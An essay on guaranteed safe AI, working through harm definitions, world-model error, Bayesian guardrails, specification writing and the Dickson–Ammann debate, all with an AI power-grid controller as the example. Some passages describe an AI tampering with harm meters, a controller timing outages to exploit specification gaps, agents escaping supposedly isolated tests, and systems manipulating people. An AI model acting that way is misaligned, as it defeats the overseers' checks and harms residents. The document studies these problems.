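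Richens, Beard and Thompson, whose harm-averse agents weigh harm against benefit, measure harm by comparing each action with a default action. Beckers and colleagues object that the default action can then never do harm. Suppose a doctor prescribes the standard medicine and the patient has a rare allergic reaction far worse than the original illness. If prescribing the medicine is the default, then by this definition the doctor did not harm the patient. Richens, Beard and Thompson answer that different questions about harm can have different defaults. Beckers and colleagues find this unsatisfying without a rule for choosing the default. The same complaint applies to some extent to their own account, since they give no general rule for choosing the default utility and expect reasonable people to disagree about it.

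In Richens, Beard and Thompson's own counterexample, a man decides not to give his golf clubs to a friend. The friend is then robbed by someone who would have been scared away by the sight of a golf club. If the default is that the friend isn't robbed, the man harmed him by keeping the clubs. Richens and colleagues think the man merely failed to help. Beckers and colleagues accept that he did harm, but add that causing harm is not the same as being to blame for it.

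The philosopher Daniel Immerman defends an account closer to the wording of Dalrymple's formula. An action is harmful, according to Immerman, in *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, if the person affected fares worse than they would have fared had the agent done nothing to them. He argues for this baseline by eliminating others:

- The person's earlier condition is a poor baseline, because a patient whose treatment slows a fatal decline ends up worse off than before, although the treatment helped.
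- What the agent would otherwise have done is also a poor baseline. In one of his cases, the basketball coach Bobby Knight chokes a philosopher, and would have dismembered him if he hadn't learned to manage his anger. The choking is still harm.
- Doing one's moral duty fails as a baseline because duty sometimes requires harm. A parent who throws a stone at a dog to stop it from attacking a child acts rightly and harms the dog.

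Doing nothing avoids all three problems. Immerman's version also differs from Dalrymple's in which harms it counts. Suppose an overload will cut power to every street in the district unless the AI system disconnects one, and the system disconnects two. If it had done nothing at all, both streets would have lost power anyway, so Dalrymple's formula counts no new harm. But if it had done nothing to just one of the two, whichever it was, that street would have kept its power, because disconnecting the other was enough. On this reading of Immerman's account, the system harmed the residents of both streets.

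The table shows what the three definitions imply for four cases.

| Case | Default action | Default utility | Worse than nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car hits the fence, and could otherwise only have carried on | No harm | Harm, but not strict harm | No harm |
| The standard medicine causes a severe reaction | No harm, if prescribing it is the default | Harm | Harm |
| The controller cuts off a street just before a tree would have | No harm | Harm | No harm |
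| The man keeps his golf clubs and his friend is robbed | No harm | Harm | No harm |

(Richens, Beard and Thompson also have an extended definition that follows the effects of an action along selected causal paths, and it can find harm in cases like that of the tree. Beckers and colleagues object that this leaves the modeller free to choose the paths.)

A safety specification based on a default utility would be considerably stricter than a new-harm bound. If the default is that a household has power, the AI system harms every household it could have reconnected after a storm but didn't, though not those that no available action could have helped. This specification would avoid the objection that a total-risk bound counts harm the system could not have prevented, and it would not reward a poor baseline. But it would be hard to check. Beckers and colleagues show that deciding whether an event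 caused harm is computationally intractable in general, though they expect most practical cases to need only a few variables. The definition also applies to one event at a time, so engineers would have to apply it to every trajectory in the model to set a limit on the probability of such harm.

Immerman's account does not count neglect as harm. If you ignore the niece you are supposed to be watching at the beach and she drowns, then on his view you have done something terrible, but you have not harmed her. An autopilot that stops flying the aircraft is a similar case. This suggests that a bound on harm, even with a carefully chosen baseline, is not a complete specification for a system with a duty to look after people. The specification also needs to state what the system must do for them.

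### When small changes decide who has an accident

All the definitions that compare two courses of events have a problem when tiny causes have large effects. Suppose the AI system changes the time at which some street lights come on. A few drivers set off several seconds earlier or later, meet different traffic, and delay other drivers. The number of accidents stays the same, but they happen to different people.

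Suppose that in a region of a million people, two people a day are seriously hurt in road accidents under either policy, and the AI system changes who is hurt without changing anyone's risk. If the reshuffle is complete, so that the victims under the two policies are unrelated, then on 86% of days somebody is hurt who would have been safe under the baseline. That is about 8,600 times the ceiling in Dalrymple's formula. Even if only one accident in a hundred moves to a different person, the figure is about 2%, or 200 times the ceiling. Almost any action would break the bound this way, and a controller could meet it reliably only by copying the baseline.

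The paralysis argument, from the philosophers Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill, leads to a similar conclusion about ordinary morality. Everyday acts such as driving to the shops change the timing of other people's lives, and so over the years cause some deaths and prevent others. If harming people is worse than failing to help them, the deaths prevented may not make up for the deaths caused, and each of us should do as little as possible. Mogensen and MacAskill intend this as a challenge to moral views that forbid doing harm, not as a recommendation. They suggest that defenders of such views might avoid the conclusion by accepting very demanding duties to benefit people in the long run.

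One reply is that only foreseeable harm should count. Armstrong and Levinstein take this approach with an AI system that makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter on the day of a very close election. The voter gets apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. They don't want to call this a high impact, because many small things could have swung such an election. They therefore ask what anyone could have predicted beforehand from knowing that the system was switched on. If Alice's chances were the same whether it was on or off, the breakfast counts as having no impact.

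For road accidents, the reply means comparing each person's risk under the AI system with their risk under the baseline. Reshuffled accidents then no longer count as harm, because everyone's risk is the same as before. This seems right, but it replaces the new-harm bound with an added-risk bound for every kind of harm that is sensitive to small changes. Added-risk bounds can also miss a transfer of harm from some members of a large group to others. A regulator could keep the new-harm bound for outages and use added risk for traffic if she can draw the line between them in advance, but some cases belong to both categories, such as accidents at a junction where the AI system has cut the power to the traffic lights.

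Another reply keeps the comparison at the level of individuals but drops the words "some person" and sets a separate limit of 10⁻⁴ a day for each individual. The reshuffled accidents fall well within this limit, because each person's probability of new harm is at most two in a million. But as already noted, with separate limits many people in a large population could come to new harm every day.

Pitcovski and Peet (2022), in *Counterfactuals, indeterminacy, and value*, argue that the difficulty is more fundamental if physical events are partly random, as some interpretations of quantum mechanics hold. Suppose someone dies at 20. In most of the ways her life could have continued, it would have been worth living, but in a few, a freak event would have left her in constant pain. Say the rest of her life would have been worth 2, 4 or 6 units in three possible continuations and −10 in a fourth.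 On the standard theory of counterfactuals, all four are equally close to what happened. It is then indeterminate whether her death harmed her by depriving her of 2 to 6 units or benefited her by sparing her 10.

Some philosophers respond that one continuation is simply the closest, and that nothing else explains why. A world model also gives exactly one trajectory under the baseline for each value of the background conditions ω, but that single answer comes from the engineer's choice of model. Other philosophers look only at what happens in most of the possible continuations. Pitcovski and Peet object that this gives odd results when the actual course of events is itself very unusual. For instance, it can imply that someone who received a benefit would also have benefited from not receiving it.

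Dalrymple tried to avoid the problem by choosing suitable applications. In his 2024 thesis, he asks that early ones be predictable in principle and "not swamped by sensitivity to initial conditions". But the areas he was considering included transport, infectious disease and weather prediction under different interventions, where small differences can grow quickly. The district's power supply comes closer to meeting the condition if the harm predicate covers only outages. The weather is then the same under both policies, and a few seconds' change in a street light does not normally affect which households lose power for more than four hours.

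## Whether the model and the definition of harm can be trusted

Whatever form a bound takes, an engineer proves it about a world model, and the proof is valid even if the model describes the district badly. Residents need to know how far the real probability could be from the computed one, and whether the formula for harm covers what they would call harm.

### How small errors add up

The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. If the model's distribution for the next step is within total variation distance ε of the real one in every state, then the model's probability of harm within T steps is within Tε of the real probability.

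We can see why by imagining the model and the real district running side by side from the same state. If two distributions are within ε of each other, one can draw from both together so that the results agree with probability at least 1 − ε. As long as they agree, both runs are in the same state, and the same reasoning applies to the next step. So the probability that the runs have diverged by step T is at most T times ε. If they haven't diverged, harm has occurred in both or in neither.

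This error must fit within the margin between the computed probability and the ceiling. With a ceiling of 10⁻⁴, that margin is at most 10⁻⁴, even if the computed probability is zero. With 24 hourly steps, ε can then be at most 10⁻⁴/24, or about 4 × 10⁻⁶. With 1,440 one-minute steps, it can be at most about 7 × 10⁻⁸.

Tε is a worst case, and some errors come much closer to it than others. Take the power line that becomes strained with probability 0.01 an hour and then goes out with probability 0.1. Its risk of an outage within 24 hours was 2.26%. Here are two ways in which the model could be wrong about a normal line, both with an ε of 0.001:

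- The line really becomes strained with probability 0.011. The true risk is then 2.48%.
- Lightning can put a normal line out directly, with probability 0.001 an hour, and the model has no such step. The true risk is then 4.56%.

Over 24 hours, the maximum change in risk, Tε, is 2.4 percentage points. The first error changes the risk by 0.22 points and the second by 2.30. A slightly wrong number often changes the risk little because something else still has to go wrong before anyone is harmed, while a missing pathway that leads straight to harm has its full effect at every step. In 2026, AI agents reached real systems from tests that their developers had assumed were isolated, a pathway that a model of those tests would have left out.

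### Errors that cancel

An added-risk bound uses two computed risks. Each can be wrong by Tε, so their difference can be wrong by 2Tε, which lowers the largest tolerable ε to about 2 × 10⁻⁶. But the difference can also be far more accurate than either risk, because some errors affect both equally and cancel out. Suppose the baseline leaves the line alone when it is strained, while the AI system disconnects some customers, which cuts the probability of an outage in the next hour from 0.1 to 0.02.

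| | Risk under baseline | Risk under AI system | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model without lightning | 2.3% | 0.5% | −1.8 points |
| Model with lightning | 4.6% | 2.8% | −1.8 points |

Leaving out the lightning makes each estimated risk about 2.3 points too low, and this full error affects a total-risk bound. The omission changes the difference between the risks by only 0.04 points. It also has little effect on a new-harm bound, because the same lightning puts the line out in both copies of a twin model.

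Errors don't cancel when they concern something only the AI system does. If its frequent switching wears out a transformer and the model leaves out wear, subtracting the baseline harm removes none of the error. Operators are also least likely to have found these errors, because they usually have years of records for the existing controller and none for the new one.

### What testing can show

An operator could instead ignore the model and watch the system run. Supporting a total-risk bound of 10⁻⁴ at 95% confidence takes about 30,000 independent harm-free days, because a system with that daily risk would have only a 5% chance of getting through them all. If one harmful day occurs during the test, the operator needs about 47,000 days in all, and if two occur, about 63,000.

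The same arithmetic applies to learning the model. To rule out a missing step with a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁶ an hour, the operator has to watch for about 720,000 hours (again 30,000 days) without seeing it. A model that engineers learn only by watching the district therefore saves no testing. A model helps when the evidence comes from elsewhere, such as a laboratory that tests thousands of cables at once or physical laws that hold in every district.

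Thirty thousand harm-free days would also support a bound on new harm, since they would be free of new harm. But the AI system in the running example harms a household on 1.5% of days, or about 450 days in 30,000. A ceiling of 10⁻⁴ would allow new harm on about three of those 450. Nobody can count how many involved new harm, because the baseline wasn't running on those days and its outcome was never observed.

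### Allowing for uncertainty in the model

An engineer who doesn't know the exact probabilities can require the bound to hold for every model in a class. Suppose she knows only that the line becomes strained with a probability between 0.008 and 0.012 an hour, and that a strained line goes out with a probability between 0.08 and 0.12. Backward recursion gives a 24-hour risk of 3.2% with the worst value at every step and 1.5% with the best. The system passes only if 3.2% is within the limit. For an added-risk bound, she should compare the two policies within each model. If she compared the AI system under its worst model with the baseline under its best, errors that affect both policies would no longer cancel.

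For some events, such as an attack on the district's main substation tomorrow, no evidence justifies even a narrow range of probabilities. Imprecise probability handles such events by using a set of distributions, without treating any of them as the right one, and taking the highest probability of harm in the set. Nora Ammann defends this approach in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She wants world models to be sound overapproximations, which means that everything the model implies is true, even if it is vague. Even without complete data about the starting conditions, such a model might imply that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, without predicting what it will be.

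A vaguer model gives a weaker bound. If an attack could have any probability up to 1 and could black out the district, the highest probability of harm is 1 and every controller fails the specification. The engineer needs something that limits the damage whatever the attacker does, such as a mechanical interlock that prevents anyone from opening both supply switches at once.

Ammann also wants a monitor to compare observations with the model's predictions while the system runs, and to hand over to a more cautious controller if they diverge. Suppose the model gives a strained line a 10% chance of going out each hour, and the monitor records six outages in 20 such hours. If the model were right, the chance of six or more outages would be only about 1%, so the monitor should hand over. Ammann's own example is Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, which learned in a simulation. The contact between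 the ball and the soft rubber was the hardest part to simulate, and the designers approximated it with three extra springs. The approximation has no certified error limit, but a monitor could detect when it stopped fitting the data.

One sceptic, commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, calls it "risible" to claim that useful sound overapproximations are feasible. The sceptic thinks monitoring is an excellent idea but says it would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. This objection seems to miss that the guarantee depends on the model, which monitoring tests. But a monitor can only react to deviations that occur. If the model omits an event with a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁶ an hour, that event happens about once in 27 years. If it leads straight to an outage, the outage is the first sign that the model is wrong.

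Ammann suggests verifying shorter periods as well, with a backup controller ready to take over, as in Dalrymple's gatekeeper. This makes each check easier, but a daily ceiling still requires the same accuracy, because the errors from the day's many checks add up.

### A bound that weighs many theories

If a bound must hold for every model in a class, a far-fetched model counts as much as a well-supported one. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, use the evidence to decide which models count. They imagine a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data, where one member is right but nobody knows which. A majority vote may overlook a danger that only the member who is right predicts. Acting on the most alarming prediction is safe, but it lets the member with the least plausible theory decide. Bengio and colleagues therefore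 look for the most alarming theory that is still plausible.

Their measure of a theory's plausibility is its posterior, which is its probability given the data. The posterior is proportional to the theory's prior, its probability before the data, times the probability that the theory assigned to the data.

The first result assumes that observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. After enough data, the theory with the highest product of posterior and predicted probability of harm predicts a probability of harm at least as high as the true one. This holds because once the true theory has the highest posterior, another theory can have a higher product only by predicting a higher probability of harm. The theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough.

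An agent's observations aren't independent, since its actions affect what it sees next. For this case, Bengio and colleagues rank the theories by posterior. They keep each theory whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those above it. The bound is the highest probability of harm that any of the remaining theories predicts. Suppose there are three theories:

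| Theory | Posterior | Predicted probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.00001 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.2 |

With α = 0.05, only the first two theories remain, and the bound is 0.001. Lowering α to 0.005 keeps the third theory too and raises the bound to 0.2. The posterior-weighted average prediction is 0.0021.

Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, this bound holds at all times if α is less than δ times the prior of the true theory. The proof resembles the one showing that a gambler can't expect to grow rich. The reciprocal of the true theory's posterior is a supermartingale, so the posterior is unlikely ever to fall far below its prior.

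Nobody knows the prior of the true theory, because nobody knows which theory is true. If that prior is one in a million and δ is 10⁻⁴, then α must be below 10⁻¹⁰, and the bound has to account for theories that the data have almost ruled out. On any given day, the probability of harm can be as high as δ plus the threshold for blocking an action, so keeping the total risk to 10⁻⁴ requires a δ below 10⁻⁴.

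The results also assume that the true theory is on the list. Bengio and colleagues use an example similar to this one to show what can happen if it isn't. A coin is fair, but the only theories with a positive prior are that it lands heads 60% of the time or 40% of the time. The evidence then keeps switching between favoring one theory and favoring the other, however many times the coin is flipped. If no theory on the list includes lightning, more data won't make the bound valid.

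They tested the bounds in a small game. An agent repeatedly chooses among ten actions, each of which has some of ten possible features. A hidden list determines which features earn a reward, and the rewards are noisy. If a reward exceeds a certain threshold, the device explodes and the game ends, so what the agent wants conflicts with safety. A guardrail blocks an action if its estimated probability of causing an explosion is above a limit. Over 10,000 games of up to 25 steps:

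- With a small α, the guardrail blocked almost everything. There were few explosions and little reward.
- With α close to 1, it rarely blocked anything, and explosions were frequent.
- With α in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the average prediction.

A large α also usually led to underestimates for the most dangerous actions, whose true probability of harm was 0.5. Even a guardrail that knew the true theory allowed many explosions when the limit was 10% per step, since 25 steps at that risk give a 93% chance of at least one. The true theory was always among the 1,024 that the agent considered, which was an important advantage.

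Another problem is that the AI system could tamper with the records of harm. While a meter works, a theory that predicts when harm occurs and one that predicts when the meter records harm predict the same data, so their relative weight doesn't change. If the system tampers with the meter, the data start to favour the second theory, and the guardrail learns the wrong definition of harm. Bengio and colleagues suggest counting tampering itself as harm. With a small enough α, both theories are likely to remain on the list while the meter works, so the guardrail could block the first attempt to tamper. No data can separate theories that differ only in their coupling, so a cautious bound on new harm has to allow for the worst of them.

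### Writing down what counts as harm

In the running example, a household counts as harmed if it spends more than four hours of a day without power, and the count restarts at midnight. A controller can therefore cut off a street from 8 p.m. until 4 a.m., which is four hours on each of two days, without causing harm by this definition. An ordinary controller would seldom do this. An AI system that has learned to meet the bound at the lowest cost might do it in every shortage, because outages timed this way don't count against the bound.

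An engineer can fix this by counting outage time over any 24-hour period. The system could then still cut off the same street for exactly four hours every day. The formula also doesn't account for a resident whose ventilator battery lasts ten minutes. Each fix removes one omission, but optimisation pushes the system towards those that remain.

Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, gives an example in which a language model wrote a specification for software that finds the elements two lists have in common. The specification requires every element of the result to be in both lists, with no duplicates, and expert reviewers labelled it "strong". But an empty result meets it even when the lists share elements. Lahiri argues that only the user can say whether a specification is correct, because there is no other record of what the user wants.

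People deliberating together could agree that nobody should go without power for long, but someone still has to choose the four hours, the midnight reset and the household as the unit. Residents are better placed than engineers to notice that ten minutes can be too long, provided they can understand the formula.

Some harms are hard to put into a formula. Deception, for example, depends on what people come to believe. Andrew Dickson points out in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that an authentic photograph can mislead when someone presents it out of context, so a rule against false statements would miss it. A formula for deception would need a world model that includes the beliefs of everyone who might see the picture.

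Loss of autonomy may leave no trace in the physical record. Suppose residents let the AI system decide when to heat their homes. Some may have chosen this freely, and others may have given in because every alternative was made tiresome, but their switches and bills would look the same in both cases.

Damage to institutions can be too slow for the specification to catch. If the control-room staff gradually lose the ability to run the network, no harmful event happens on any single day. An engineer could use a proxy, such as the number of staff who pass an annual test, but the operator could then meet the requirement by making the test easier.

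### How well people and language models write specifications

Temporal logic is easy to misread. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) found that learners and researchers made similar mistakes. *STL* (2023) concluded from tests on people that temporal logic formulas are not inherently easy to interpret, and that experts overestimate how easy they are.

Language models can now do much of the work of translating requirements into temporal logic. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) gave six models 15 requirements from real software documents, with five attempts at each. The best model, GPT 5.2, was right on 83% of single attempts, and the worst on 63%. Of the 450 formulas, 23 were dangerously wrong, because they could be true even when the system violated the requirement.

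One requirement allowed a manual override except under two conditions. A typical wrong formula allowed the override when neither condition held but placed no restriction on it when either did, and that restriction was the purpose of the requirement. Across all six models, only 17% of attempts at this requirement were correct. Newcomb and Ochoa tested models from 2025, and later ones may do better.

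A well-formed formula can still have the wrong meaning. *LTLGuard* (2026) gave small language models help with grammar and relevant examples, which raised Mistral-7B's share of well-formed formulas from 10% to 93%, but only 39% were correct in meaning. English and Walker (2025), in *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation*, found that existing systems translate sentences reliably but have difficulty linking the terms to a particular state space. In the district, this means linking "without power" to the right meter readings.

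Letting a model see the system while it writes the specification is also risky. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave GPT-5.5 and two other models a requirement in words and a program that might be faulty. Of the 1,403 programs, 903 were wrong. A correct specification should make a wrong program fail the check, but some wrong programs passed because the specification was too weak to expose the fault or had copied it. More elaborate prompting didn't fully solve the problem.

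The evidence for human review, the obvious safeguard, is discouraging. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) asked 86 Python programmers whether short formal statements correctly described what a function does. The programmers correctly judged 74% of the correct statements but only 49% of the incorrect ones, which is no better than chance. They were about equally confident in both cases. Plain-English explanations did not help overall, and poor ones made the programmers more confident.

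Formal proof catches some errors that reviewers miss. *AuXSpec* (2026) reports confirmed errors in 22 of 300 reference problems used to test specification writers. Among 14 problems with errors in the specification, only three had errors that both human review and attempts at proof detected, which is a good reason to use both methods.

People may do better at judging examples than formulas. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a tool that finds inputs for which candidate programs give different results and asks the user which result is right. In a study of 15 professional developers, using it raised the share of AI-written code they judged correctly from 40% to 84%. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) applies a similar idea to temporal logic. The user labels example trajectories as acceptable or not, and each label eliminates the formulas inconsistent with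 it. An engineer could show residents the outage from 8 p.m. to 4 a.m. and ask whether it counts as harm. However, the method can only choose among the formulas it considers, so labeling examples can't add ventilators to the specification if none of those formulas includes them.

These studies concern ordinary temporal logic and program specifications. A bound on new harm also needs a probability limit, a baseline and a shared set of background conditions, so there are more places to make a mistake.

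### The case against guaranteed safe AI, and the reply

Dickson argues that all this makes strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats unrealistic in the near term, and his criticism includes the scheme of Dalrymple and colleagues. One of his examples is the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers formally verified that bugs in the onboard software would not make it fail, but they proved nothing about the landing itself or about a short circuit in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software, so even perfect verification of the software would leave roughly 80% of the risk.

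The threats that worry people most are harder to model than a landing. Dickson argues that predicting exactly what a new virus would do to a person would require simulating a human body, with its 36 trillion cells, for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one minimal cell. The model would also need accurate data about the body's initial state, and a map of about a millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes. He doubts that AI will remove these obstacles in time, because an AI system able to do so might itself be the danger people wanted to guard against.

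Dickson also says that advocates want proofs of a 0% failure rate. Martinez Suñe replies that this misdescribes the proposal, since a specification can set a limit on the probability of harm. But this doesn't answer the rest of the objection, because a small probability computed from a bad model is no more reliable than a probability of zero computed from the same model.

Ammann answers that a guarantee needs a true model, but that the model can be much coarser than reality. To show that a virus can't infect people, she says, it would be enough to check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells and show that no pair lets the virus in. This wouldn't require simulating a body. The test would also rule out some useful gene therapies, which she accepts for the sake of caution.

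In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that the biological modelling such proposals require is far beyond the state of the art. It would involve quantum chemistry, and nobody knows what about 40% of human RNA does. Ammann's simplification makes the problem much smaller, but she agrees that her wider plan for biosecurity is too hard for current capabilities. The check also rules out only the virus's routes into cells that the model includes, so an unknown route would be another missing pathway.

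Another of Dickson's objections applies even if the model is perfect. A proof describes a particular machine, and a buyer can't easily confirm that the one she receives matches it and has no manufacturing defect or hidden backdoor. He concludes that guarantees would require intensive physical inspections. Ammann proposes cryptographic methods and special hardware to tie a proof to a system. These could show that nobody has swapped the district's controller, but they wouldn't reveal a corroded switch.

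The two sides are closer on where the approach could work. Ammann recommends it for fields that scientists understand well and where small differences don't grow out of control, such as electrical grids and supply chains. She doesn't think it is promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety. Dickson expects formal verification to keep making software and vehicles safer, but doesn't expect proofs that a vehicle will never crash.

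They remain far apart on highly capable systems. Ammann hopes to use systems that are too dangerous for people to deal with directly because the systems might manipulate them. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone could soundly overapproximate human psychology, or specify that an AI system won't exploit it. Ammann proposes limiting what the system can communicate. If a verifier proves that a solution is the only correct one, the system can only give that solution or decline to answer, which conveys at most one bit of information. This could work for a scheduling problem with a single best answer, but a system that advises people or negotiates with them has to communicate more.
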